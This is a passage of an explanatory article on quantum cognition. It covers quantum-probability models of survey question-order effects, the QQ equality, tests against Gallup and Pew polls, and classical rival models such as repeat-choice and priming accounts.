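# Quantum cognition and quantum-like models of language: the claims and how to test them

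## Quantum probability without quantum physics

Quantum cognition is a research programme in psychology that applies the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but not its physics, to how people answer survey questions, judge what is likely, choose between gambles, or decide whether an olive is a fruit. It began in the 1990s. A related line of work applies the same mathematics to words and texts. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of probability judgement, decision making, combined concepts, similarity, causal inference, memory and perception, which make up a fair part of a cognitive psychology course.

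Researchers turned to this mathematics to explain several puzzling findings. The order of two survey questions can change the answers. People sometimes rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. They may make the same choice whether they hear good news or bad, but a different choice when they hear nothing. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, describe such results as hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with classical probability theory. Psychologists usually turn instead to heuristics, rules of thumb that each account for a particular kind of error. Pothos and Busemeyer place quantum probability between classical probability and heuristics. Its axioms are less restrictive than the classical ones, but the same few axioms must still account for several findings.

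A quantum-like model uses the mathematics of quantum theory outside physics and makes no claim about quantum processes in the brain. A classical model uses probabilities that obey the ordinary rules, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wrote down as axioms in 1933. Classical models can go well beyond idealised reasoning to include noise, memory, or variables for the context in which somebody asks a question. This matters whenever a researcher reports that "classical probability" has failed.

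### Events as sets, events as subspaces

Suppose a survey asks two yes-no questions about a mayor: is she honest (question A), and is she competent (question B)? Classical probability starts from a set containing every state the respondent's opinions could be in. "Yes to A" is a subset of it, "yes to B" is another, and "yes to both" is the region where they overlap. A probability is a weight on these subsets. The overlap of A with B is the same region as the overlap of B with A, so order has no place in the description. And the states that give yes to B divide cleanly into those that also give yes to A and those that give no to A:

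P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B)

This is the law of total probability.

Quantum probability replaces the set with a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with lengths and angles, usually with complex numbers as coordinates. An event is a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, or one with more dimensions. The yes and no answers to a question are subspaces at right angles to each other. The state vector, an arrow of length one, represents the respondent's beliefs. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the state vector's perpendicular projection onto that answer's subspace. The operation that produces the projection is called a projector, and the squaring rule is called the Born rule, after the physicist Max Born. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the projections onto the yes and no subspaces sum to the squared length of the state vector, so the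 two probabilities add up to one.

Gleason's 1957 theorem leaves little choice about the squaring. In three or more dimensions, any rule that assigns additive probabilities to subspaces must be the Born rule, applied either to one state vector or to a probabilistic mixture of several.

In a numerical version of the mayor survey, "yes to A" lies along the horizontal axis of a plane and "no to A" along the vertical. The line for "yes to B" tilts 30 degrees up from the horizontal, and the state vector points 60 degrees up. The probability of yes to A is the squared cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.25. The state vector is 30 degrees from the "yes to B" line, so the probability of yes to B is the squared cosine of 30 degrees, or 0.75.

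An answer also changes the state. After a yes to A, the new state vector is the old one projected onto the "yes to A" line and rescaled to length one. Asking A again immediately is therefore certain to give another yes. Asking B next gives yes with probability 0.75, because the two lines are 30 degrees apart. So the probability of yes to A and then yes to B is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. In the other order it is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so asking B first triples the probability of two yeses. That 0.56 is also larger than the 0.25 probability of yes to A asked alone, which would be impossible if the two yeses were overlapping subsets. The quantum account of the Linda problem starts from this result.

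Brody (2023) showed in *Quantum formalism for the dynamics of cognitive psychology* that when a person takes in information, projection, the rule for changing the state, amounts to Bayesian updating, the classical method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The quantum and classical theories differ only on questions of the kind just described, where the lines for one question are tilted relative to the lines for the other.

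### What makes two questions incompatible

Such questions are incompatible. Applying the projector for A and then the projector for B gives a different result from applying them in the reverse order, so the projectors do not commute. No state vector makes the answers to both questions certain. For example, when a respondent has just said yes to B, their state vector lies exactly on the "yes to B" line, and a yes to A then has probability 0.75.

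Quantum theory also allows compatible questions, and for those its probabilities are classical. In *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, Wang and Busemeyer (2015) explain that compatibility in a case like the mayor's would require a space of at least four dimensions, with one axis for each pair of answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no). The state vector then has a coordinate for every combination, and the order of the questions no longer matters. Ten yes-no questions would need 1,024 axes in the compatible version, whereas ten tilted pairs of lines fit in the same plane. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that people build the larger space only for combinations they know well and otherwise use the smaller one.

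That is a reasonable psychological idea, but nothing in the mathematics determines which real questions are incompatible. Wang and Busemeyer grant that researchers can so far only speculate about this, and they test the speculation by looking for order effects. But if order effects are the only evidence that two questions are incompatible, incompatibility cannot also explain the order effects. The account needs an independent sign of incompatibility, and the obvious candidate is how familiar the questions are. Wang and Busemeyer cite two field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, in which order effects on issue opinions shrank as the vote approached. This fits their account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that voters had made up their minds by then.

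### Two routes to one answer

The law of total probability fails for incompatible questions. Suppose a respondent can reach yes to B by two routes, one through yes to A and one through no to A. Each step has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is a probability, and a route's amplitude is the product of the amplitudes of its steps. If she is evenly balanced on A, each answer to A has an amplitude of size 0.707 (the square root of one half). If either answer leaves her evenly balanced on B, the step to yes on B also has an amplitude of size 0.707, so each route has an amplitude of size 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5.

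An amplitude has a size and a direction. The angle between two amplitudes is their relative phase, θ, which works like the offset between two waves. The two routes have amplitudes 0.5 and 0.5eⁱᶿ, where eⁱᶿ is a complex number with size one and angle θ.

If the interviewer asks A first, the respondent goes down one route or the other. The rule is to square and then add: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whatever θ may be. This is the classical sum. If the interviewer skips A, the rule is to add and then square:

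P(yes to B) = |0.5 + 0.5eⁱᶿ|² = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 cos θ = 0.5(1 + cos θ)

The extra piece, 0.5 cos θ, is the interference term. When θ is 0 degrees, the two routes reinforce each other and yes is certain. The probability of yes falls to 0.75 at 60 degrees, to the classical 0.5 at 90 degrees, and to 0 at 180 degrees, where the routes cancel. The probability of no to B is 0.5(1 − cos θ), so the probabilities of the two answers still sum to one.

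The general case has the same form. Write ψ for the state vector and P_A and P_B for the projectors onto yes to A and yes to B. Since every vector is the sum of its shadow on "yes to A" and its shadow on "no to A", Pothos and Busemeyer split the probability of B as follows, with I for the operation that leaves a vector alone:

‖P_B ψ‖² = ‖P_B P_A ψ‖² + ‖P_B (I − P_A) ψ‖² + Δ

The first two terms on the right are the probabilities of reaching yes to B by way of each answer to A. The interference term Δ is the cross term from squaring the sum of the two pieces. If the questions are compatible, the pieces are perpendicular, Δ is zero, and the classical law holds. In the mayor example, the probability of a yes to B was 0.75 when B was asked alone. With A asked first, each route contributes about 0.19 and the total is 0.375, so Δ is also 0.375. That example used only real numbers, so interference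 does not depend on complex numbers. Complex numbers only allow the size of the interference to vary smoothly, and whether any psychological data call for them is a separate question.

θ has no effect on the answers people give to A and then B, so those answers cannot reveal its value. In this example it affects only the probability of yes to B when B is asked alone. Some value of θ will match any result from 0 to 1, so the model is guaranteed to fit. Blutner and beim Graben, who are sympathetic to the programme, also object in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) that quantum approaches bring in extra parameters that researchers can fit to the data without explaining them. A quantum-like model can fail a test only when something else fixes θ beforehand, or when the model has a consequence that holds for every θ and every angle. The QQ equality, a prediction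 about survey answers in the two question orders, is one such consequence.

### Superposition and ignorance

The respondent in the two-route example was in a superposition on question A, meaning that her state was a weighted sum of "yes" and "no" and she had no definite answer until somebody asked. This differs from having an answer that the interviewer does not know. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two survey questions. Asked whether they smoke, 21 of 100 people say yes. Each person was or was not a smoker before the survey, so the probability of 0.21 reflects a lack of knowledge about a settled fact. Asked whether they favour nuclear energy, 31 say yes, but some of the 100 had probably never formed a view and came up with an answer only when asked.

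Many psychologists who have no interest in quantum theory would accept that people construct opinions on the spot, and a classical model can describe this without a Hilbert space. For example, a respondent who tosses a mental coin when asked, and then remembers how it landed, had no answer beforehand. The quantum treatment adds interference, a specific way in which an unasked question can affect the answer to another.

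Real samples contain both kinds of uncertainty, because respondents differ from one another and some of them are also undecided. The tool for this is the density matrix, a table of numbers that represents a probabilistic mixture of state vectors. Take two groups. In one, half the members are firmly "yes" on A and half are firmly "no". In the other, everybody is in the balanced superposition with phase θ. Their density matrices are:

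| | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|
| Half firm yes, half firm no | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Everyone in superposition | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5e⁻ⁱᶿ and 0.5eⁱᶿ |

The diagonal of the density matrix gives the probabilities for question A, which are the same for both groups. The general form of the Born rule multiplies the density matrix by the projector for an answer and adds up the diagonal of the result. For question B in this example, that comes to half the sum of all four entries, which is 0.5 for the divided group and 0.5(1 + cos θ) for the undecided one. The interference term, 0.5 cos θ, comes from the off-diagonal entries. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compares state vectors with density matrices for psychological use, and projection with more general kinds of measurement. The most general kind is the quantum instrument,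 which includes projection as a special case and can be any rule that quantum theory permits for giving both the probability of an answer and the state after it.

### Where the programme came from

One central idea, complementarity, may have started in psychology. It is the principle that two descriptions can exclude each other while both remain necessary. Wang and Busemeyer trace it to William James, who in 1890 described parts of a divided consciousness as "complementary". Niels Bohr introduced the word into physics in 1927 and soon suggested that it also applied to mental life. Historians still argue over whether he got it from James.

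The modern work dates from the 1990s. In *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes*, Aerts and Aerts (1995) asked how statistics should account for the observer's effect, judged classical probability inadequate, and used a model intermediate between classical and quantum statistics. Diederik Aerts, a physicist in Brussels, traces his interest to the late 1970s in *Quantum theory and human perception of the macro-world*. He was then puzzling over why standard quantum theory could not describe two things that are separate, as everyday objects are. Robert Bordley applied quantum probability to decision making in 1998, and Andrei Khrennikov applied it to psychology more broadly in 1999.

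Soon afterwards, Atmanspacher, Römer and Walach, in *Weak Quantum Theory*, described three ways to use quantum notions outside physics. The first is to hold that every apparent case is actually quantum physics. The second is to suppose that the full formalism has non-physical realisations as well as physical ones. The third is to keep only the parts of the formalism that still make sense outside physics. They chose the third because they thought neither of the others would work for the psychological and philosophical problems they had in mind. Most later work in psychology has taken the second option and kept the Hilbert space and the Born rule.

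Quantum models reached language indirectly, through work on concepts and document retrieval. Liane Gabora and Aerts began modelling concepts this way in 2002. Dominic Widdows and Stanley Peters used a quantum-logical version of "not" in a search system in 2003, and in 2004 the computer scientist Keith van Rijsbergen published a book that reformulated document retrieval in quantum terms. In psychology, Pothos and Busemeyer trace the wider application to experimental data to a 2009 special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*.

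### A quantum brain, a modelling language, or quantum meaning

People tend to assume that "quantum cognition" means a quantum brain, and some researchers do think the brain works that way. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) recounts a proposal by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that quantum computation takes place in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a neuron its shape, and that connections between neurons spread one entangled quantum state across the cortex. The standard objection is Max Tegmark's calculation in 2000 that such states would break down in the brain far too quickly to compute anything useful.

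Hardly anything in quantum cognition depends on whether the brain uses quantum physics. The introductory article *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* sets aside the question of whether the brain is a quantum computer at the start. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues, in a 2018 draft that shares its title with the overview by Huang and colleagues, assume "a fully classical brain". Blutner and beim Graben explain how such a brain might look quantum-like from outside. They point out that most measurements in neuroscience, such as electroencephalography, are coarse and lump together many fine-grained states of the network. Earlier work by beim Graben and Atmanspacher had shown that a classical system observed this coarsely can have incompatible properties. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a survey of the evidence for quantum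 effects in living things, warns that a successful quantum-like description of behaviour is not evidence of quantum physics in the tissue.

Busemeyer, Pothos and most of their colleagues claim that quantum probability is a useful language for modelling thought. This doesn't imply that thought is a quantum physical process, just as using the mathematics of particles jostling in a liquid to describe stock prices doesn't imply that prices are particles. But how useful quantum probability is depends on which models it is compared with. According to Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, most of the literature has compared quantum models that use projection with Bayesian models in which giving an answer leaves the mental state unchanged. Those Bayesian models do worse because they cannot produce order effects. Tull and Ozawa then prove that if a classical model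 may also change its state with each answer, some such model will fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence. The claim that only quantum probability can model such data is therefore false. It can still be claimed that a quantum-like model with few adjustable parameters predicts results that a classical model could only be built to fit afterwards.

Aerts and the Brussels group hold that concepts and meanings themselves have quantum structure, not just that quantum theory is a useful language for describing them. In their models, the state vector represents the state of a concept rather than a person's beliefs, and the people in the experiment act as contexts that change that state. In one of their examples, *Pet* is unlikely to become *Snake* when people simply name a typical pet, but much more likely to do so after a remark that the owner is a weird person. They acknowledge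 that this view departs from other approaches in the field, though they too do not rely on microscopic quantum processes in the brain.

Advocates of quantum meaning argue that data can establish it whatever their source. Aerts (2008), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, derives inequalities that judgements about category membership must satisfy if a classical model is to exist, finds published data that violate them, and constructs a quantum model that reproduces the data. He regards these results together as proof of quantum structure. The violations rule out the classical models that his inequalities describe, but not others, such as a model in which a word's meaning shifts between one question and the next. The quantum model shows that a quantum description is possible, but a flexible enough formalism can describe a great many data sets. Showing that meaning itself has quantum structure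 would also require ruling out the remaining classical explanations.

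## Question order in opinion polls

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. When the question about each man came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore, a gap of 18 percentage points. When it came second, 57% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of 3 points.

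In a 2002 review of order effects, David Moore gave this poll as an example of a consistency effect, in which answers about two people move closer together. In a contrast effect they move apart, as in a 1995 poll about the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. An additive effect raises the share of yes answers to whichever question comes second, and a subtractive effect lowers it.

Survey researchers usually explain such results by saying the first question sets a standard of comparison for the second. Order effects are common but far from universal. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel whether they would endorse government support for other people in Germany, and EU support for other people in the EU. An earlier study on Germany and Europe had found an order effect, but this one found none. Höhne and Goerres suggest that people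 hold firm views on the subject, though they did not measure how firm.

A standard of comparison explains why answers might shift but doesn't predict the size of the shift. Quantum-like models became interesting for the study of question order because one of them makes an exact numerical prediction.

### Two lines 45 degrees apart

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) introduces its model with a plane like the one in the mayor example. The lines for "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore" are 45 degrees apart. The state vector lies between them, about 33 degrees from the Clinton line and 12 degrees from the Gore line. Squaring the cosines of these last two angles gives the probability of a yes to each question when it comes first, which is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore.

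If the interviewer asks about Gore first, a respondent who says yes ends up on the "yes to Gore" line, and one who says no ends up on the "no to Gore" line. Both lines are 45 degrees from "yes to Clinton", so either respondent then says yes to Clinton with probability 0.50. The total probability of a yes to Clinton is therefore 0.96 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.50. In the other order, the probability of a yes to Gore is 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.50. The model therefore predicts a 26-point gap between Gore and Clinton when each is asked about first, and no gap when each is asked about second.

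Wang and Busemeyer chose these numbers to reproduce the consistency effect, and the example does narrow the gap between Clinton and Gore. But it lowers both men's figures, Clinton's from 0.70 to 0.50 and Gore's from 0.96 to 0.50, whereas Clinton's figure rose in the poll.

No angle makes the plane fit these results. If each answer is a line in the plane and the angle is the same for every respondent, the share of yes answers to the second question must lie between the shares of yes and no answers to the first. Among respondents who answered yes or no to both questions, 53% said yes to Clinton when he came first. The share saying yes to Gore afterwards should then have been between 47% and 53%, but it was 67%. In their 2015 article on complementarity, Wang and Busemeyer call the plane a "toy" example. Their actual model allows any number of dimensions, and an answer can be a plane or a larger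 subspace instead of a line.

### The QQ equality

Even with that much freedom, the model has to obey the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). Whatever the dimensions, angles and state vector, the probability that a respondent gives different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The proof takes a few lines. Write A and B for the projectors onto the two yes answers, ψ for the state vector and 1 for the operation that leaves a vector alone. The probability of yes to A and then yes to B is the squared length of BAψ. Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, so this squared length equals the inner product of ψ with ABAψ. The operator for two yeses in this order is therefore ABA. The projectors onto the no answers are 1 − A and 1 − B, so the operator for two noes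 is (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A), which multiplies out to 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA. Adding the two operators cancels ABA:

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The probability of giving the same answer to both questions is therefore the same in either order, and so is the probability of giving different answers.

The proof works in any number of dimensions and does not require complex numbers. The equality also holds when averaged over respondents with different beliefs, or even different angles between the questions, because it only adds up probabilities. In the mayor example, asking about competence first tripled the probability of two yeses but cut the probability of two noes from 0.56 to 0.19, so their sum stayed at 0.75.

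The Clinton–Gore poll shows the same pattern, with smaller shifts. These are the proportions among respondents who gave a yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

Asking about Gore first raised "yes to both" by 7.3 points and lowered "no to both" by 7.6 points. The share of respondents who said yes to one question and no to the other was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer call the difference between these shares q. The model requires q to be zero, apart from sampling error, and here it is −0.0031.

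### How well the prediction has held up

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and on two laboratory experiments of their own. In the table, an order effect is the change in the share of yes answers when a question moves from first to second. A z value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a statistically significant departure from q = 0.

| Questions | Order effect, first topic | Order effect, second topic | q | z |
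|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | +0.053 | −0.095 | −0.0031 | −0.11 |
| Gingrich and Dole | −0.068 | +0.027 | −0.0031 | −0.09 |
| White and black racial hostility, poll | +0.123 | +0.099 | −0.0189 | −0.74 |
| Pete Rose and Joe Jackson | −0.123 | −0.127 | +0.1514 | 5.30 |
| White and black racial hostility, laboratory | +0.227 | +0.154 | +0.0757 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative action by race and by gender, laboratory | +0.069 | −0.054 | +0.0430 | 0.83 |

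Five of the six pass, but a pass is weaker evidence when the sample is small. With about 440 people in each order, the Clinton–Gore poll has a margin of error of roughly 0.055 on q, about as large as the order effect on Clinton. The laboratory experiments had only 224 participants each and a margin of about 0.12, so a q of 0.0757 passes, though it would clearly have failed in a large poll.

The failure came from a July 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When the question about Rose came first, 34% of respondents gave different answers about the two men, compared with 19% when the question about Jackson came first. Most of the difference came from people who thought Rose should be eligible but Jackson should not. They made up 32% of respondents when Rose came first and 12% when Jackson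 did.

Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to the wording. The interviewer introduced each question by saying why the player was ineligible, Rose over charges of gambling on games and Jackson over charges of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. The proof of the QQ equality assumes that only the answer to the first question changes a respondent's state before the second. In this poll, respondents also received new information between the two answers.

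*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background sentence could count as part of the question. The poll would then consist of two longer questions with nothing in between, and the equality should still nearly hold. This objection works if hearing the sentence and answering the question together amount to a single projection. But if the sentence changes a respondent's beliefs and the change lasts, the combined step is no longer a projection, and the proof does not apply. Wang and Busemeyer's explanation is therefore possible, but weaker than they suggest when they say their model predicts the failure. The model no longer guarantees the equality in this case, but it gives no reason to expect a gap of 15 points. A simpler explanation is that people who had just refused Jackson felt they could not fairly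 admit Rose. A poll without the background sentences could help decide between the two explanations.

The largest test came a year later, when Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) examined 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each, along with the two laboratory experiments. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* reported strong support for the equality. This is the best evidence in the debate over question order, since no single poll is precise enough to settle the matter.

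But many of the seventy surveys use the same questions, so they do not cover seventy independent topics. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions behind the 72 data sets. Sixty-six are Pew Research Center surveys from 2001 to 2011. In 26 of these, Pew asked respondents whether they approved of the president's performance and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In another 15, it asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. So 41 of the 72 data sets use only two pairs of questions. The Rose–Jackson poll is not on the list.

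Some of these surveys show sizeable order effects. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll that used the first of those pairs. When the question about George W. Bush's performance came first, 88% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 78% when it did not. But where order makes little difference, the equality holds almost automatically, because all the proportions stay about the same. The demanding tests are therefore the 17 data sets that Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, count as having an overall order effect above 0.1 on the 2014 study's measure. That measure adds the sizes of the changes in "yes to both" and "no to both", does the same for the two mixed answers, and takes the larger total.

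Later work has extended the idea more than it has repeated the surveys. Yearsley and Trueblood (2017) asked people to estimate the chances that candidates would win the 2016 US presidential nominations, given that they had won or lost two particular primaries. Costello and Watts report that the order in which people read about the primaries changed their estimates, but a version of the QQ equality held on average. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* adds that almost all the observed results fell within the range produced by simulations of the quantum-like model. Because the experiment used numerical estimates, it does not directly replicate the finding about yes-no answers. A recent review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, describes the equality as corroborated in studies of attitudes, perception and memory, and stresses that the model has no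 free parameter that could be adjusted to fit results that violate the equality.

That is true of the equality, but it is only one of the things a quantum-like model implies about a poll.

### Why one line per answer is too few

If each answer is a single line in a plane, the model makes a much stronger prediction. The chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton must equal the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore. Once a respondent has said yes to the first question, her state vector lies along that yes line, whatever her earlier opinion was. The chance that she says yes to the second question then depends only on the angle between the two yes lines, which is the same in either order. The two no lines are also the same angle apart, because each is perpendicular to its yes line, so the chance of a no after a no is the same too.

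Four conditional probabilities must therefore be equal:

p(B yes | A yes) = p(A yes | B yes) = p(B no | A no) = p(A no | B no)

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations, together with a matching set for different answers. Any data that satisfy them also satisfy the QQ equality, but data can satisfy the QQ equality without satisfying them. The Clinton–Gore poll is an example:

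| First answer | Second answer | Proportion giving the second answer after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore | 0.92 |
| Yes to Gore | Yes to Clinton | 0.74 |
| No to Clinton | No to Gore | 0.62 |
| No to Gore | No to Clinton | 0.89 |

These four numbers form six pairs, and Boyer-Kassem and colleagues find a significant difference in five of them, even after a strict correction for making six comparisons. Only 0.92 and 0.89 do not differ significantly. Of the 72 data sets, 65 show a significant difference in at least one pair. The other seven show no significant order effect, so a classical model can account for them. The two laboratory experiments each show a significant difference in only one pair, but they have the smallest samples.

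The result rules out models in which each answer is a line and the angle between the questions is the same for everybody. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that it also rules out models in which the angle differs from person to person, because equations that hold for each person also hold for the average person. But a poll doesn't measure that average, because the people who said yes to Clinton over-represent those who were already likely to say yes.

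Suppose, for example, that half the respondents always say yes to both questions, which corresponds to an angle of 0 degrees. The other half are evenly balanced on both questions, and their lines are 45 degrees apart. Each half satisfies the equations, but the whole sample fails the test, because 83% of those who say yes to A then say yes to B, while only 50% of those who say no to A then say no to B.

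An 1875 theorem by Camille Jordan implies that any two projectors on a finite-dimensional space split it into separate blocks of one or two dimensions. For two yes-no questions, a model with many dimensions therefore gives the same probabilities as a mixed population in which some people have firm answers and each of the others is described by a two-dimensional model, with an angle between the questions that can differ from person to person. A poll of this kind cannot show whether the extra dimensions describe the richness of one person's beliefs or just differences between people.

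The Clinton–Gore poll is easy to fit in this way. In one mixture that fits, 40.2% of respondents are firmly yes to both men, 18.9% firmly no to both, 14.4% firmly yes to Gore only and 1.5% firmly yes to Clinton only. The remaining quarter have lines 30 degrees apart, and they say yes with probability 0.47 when the first question is about Clinton and 0.87 when it is about Gore. This mixture matches all eight proportions in the poll to within 0.3 percentage points. But it uses seven adjustable numbers to match a table with only six independent ones, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The data could have contradicted only the QQ equality.

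Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. They accept that answers with more dimensions remain possible, but want researchers to say what the extra dimensions stand for and to test what else they imply. They suggest, for example, looking for elementary questions, whose answers are single lines, and applying the Grand Reciprocity equations to those. Nobody has yet identified such questions. Extra dimensions also don't solve a problem that Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, which is that projection cannot account for both order effects and people's tendency to repeat an earlier answer.

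### Classical models that give the same equality

Every model that uses projection must satisfy the QQ equality, so a clear violation in the data counts against all of them. Data that fit the equality are weaker evidence for these models, because other models may satisfy it too. *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015), which itself takes a quantum approach, makes this point and describes the equality as a test of "quantumness" only in this limited sense.

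Wang and Busemeyer also considered two kinds of classical model. A Bayesian model can produce order effects if it treats "A came first" and "B came first" as events. It then has a separate set of probabilities for each order, and nothing connects the two sets. A Markov model, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one, can store the first answer in its state and let it influence the second. Wang and Busemeyer argue that neither kind of model satisfies the equality in general. They are correct, but their argument leaves open whether some psychologically sensible classical model does. Tull and Ozawa point out that even simple deterministic classical models, in which each answer changes the mental state by a fixed rule, can both produce order effects and satisfy the equality.

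The most direct reply is *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, by Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2017). They describe a class of repeat-choice models. Some of these models yield the QQ equality as a parameter-free prediction, and others make it very likely in advance. They report that the models account for the 2014 data about as well as the quantum-like model does.

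A minimal version shows how repetition can do this. Suppose every respondent has a settled opinion on both questions, but a fraction r of them, whatever their opinions, simply repeat their first answer when the second question comes. The probability of giving the same answer twice is then

r + (1 − r) × (share who hold the same opinion on both)

Order does not appear in this formula, so the equality holds exactly. Order effects still occur because people who repeat their first answer pull the second result towards the first. If r is about a third, Clinton should rise from 53% to 61% when he comes second, and Gore should fall from 76% to 69%. The observed figures were 59% and 67%, and the differences from the predictions are well within sampling error. For this poll, a model based only on the familiar habit of repeating an answer does better than the 45-degree example, which predicts a fall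 for Clinton.

The minimal version can't explain every poll. It always pulls the two answers together, so it predicts that Gingrich would gain from Dole's higher rating, but his share of yes answers fell from 48% to 41%. It also can't account for both answers rising at once, as happened with racial hostility. Explaining contrast and additive effects takes richer versions, which are somewhat less simple.

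Kellen and colleagues also object to the way the 2014 study pooled respondents. Some classical models may be correct for each individual and still fail when a researcher treats everyone in the sample as alike. They find that pooling causes such models to be wrongly rejected too often to ignore. The quantum-like model does not necessarily have this problem, because if the QQ equality holds for each person, it also holds for the average. Comparing the models fairly will therefore require data on individuals.

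### Priming and the direction of the effect

The QQ equality does not predict the direction of an order effect. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, the direction depends on a similarity index for the two questions, which is about 0.84 for Clinton and Gore. But they calculate the index from the order effects themselves, so it cannot predict them. They propose a stronger test with three questions, in which the indices for A–B and B–C would predict the index for A–C. That prediction relies on the two-dimensional version of the model, which fails the Grand Reciprocity equations.

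Costello and Watts offer a classical account that does predict the direction of order effects. In their model, people judge how likely something is by drawing a sample of memories and counting how many fit, with occasional miscounts. They developed the model to explain regularities in probability estimates, including the addition law, and then extended it to question order through priming. Answering question B makes the memories that counted as yes to B more active, so people are more likely to draw them again for question A. If yes answers to the two questions tend to go together, a yes to A becomes more likely.

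Let a and b be the chances of a yes to A and to B when each comes first. When the question comes second, the model changes these chances to a + k and b + k, where

k = s(1 − 2d)² × [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]

Here s is the strength of the priming and d is the rate of miscounting. The bracket is positive when a yes to one question makes a yes to the other more likely, and negative when it makes a yes to the other less likely.

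To derive the QQ equality, Costello and Watts calculate the probability of two yeses by multiplying the chance of a yes to the first question by the overall chance of a yes to the second. In the Clinton–Gore poll, when Gore came first, 0.7616 of respondents said yes to Gore and 0.5880 said yes to Clinton. The product is 0.448, but 0.5625 said yes to both. When Clinton came first, the product is 0.356, but the observed share was 0.490. The products are too low because they treat the two answers as independent, when people who trusted one man were much more likely to trust the other.

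Costello and Watts could answer that the product applies to each respondent separately. Someone who thinks well of the administration would have a high chance of saying yes to each question, and someone who doesn't would have a low chance. The pooled answers would then be correlated even if each person's two answers were independent. This defence is fair, but it makes the step untestable with polls that ask each person only once.

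The algebra also has a problem. The derivation adds k to both the chance of a yes and the chance of a no, so that the two-noes total mirrors the two-yeses total, but the two chances then sum to 1 + 2k. They can sum to 1 if a yes to B makes a yes to A more likely and a no to B makes a no to A more likely. However, the average shift in the chance of a yes to A is then k(2b − 1) instead of k, and Costello and Watts did not test that version against the surveys.

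Costello and Watts tested whether the order effect on a question rises with a measure of how strongly the two answers depend on each other. The correlation is 0.41 over all 72 data sets and 0.71 in the 17 with the largest order effects. They are right that the quantum-like model makes no comparable prediction.

But the correlations probably overstate the success. For question A, the order effect is the share who say yes to A when it is asked second minus the share who say yes when it is asked first. The dependence measure is p(B yes, then A yes) − p(B yes) × p(A yes). A larger share saying yes to B and then to A raises both quantities, and a larger share saying yes to A when it is asked first lowers both. Sampling error in either share therefore moves both quantities in the same direction, which would produce some positive correlation even if priming had no effect. Costello and Watts do not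 report how much of the 0.41 or the 0.71 comes from this overlap.

The model also has trouble explaining the poll that started the discussion. Because k is the same for both questions and the dependence between the Clinton and Gore answers is positive in either order, priming should move both answers in the same direction. But Clinton rose 5 points when he came second, while Gore fell 9. The same objection applies to every clear consistency or contrast effect, because in both, one answer goes up while the other goes down.

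## Asking the same question again

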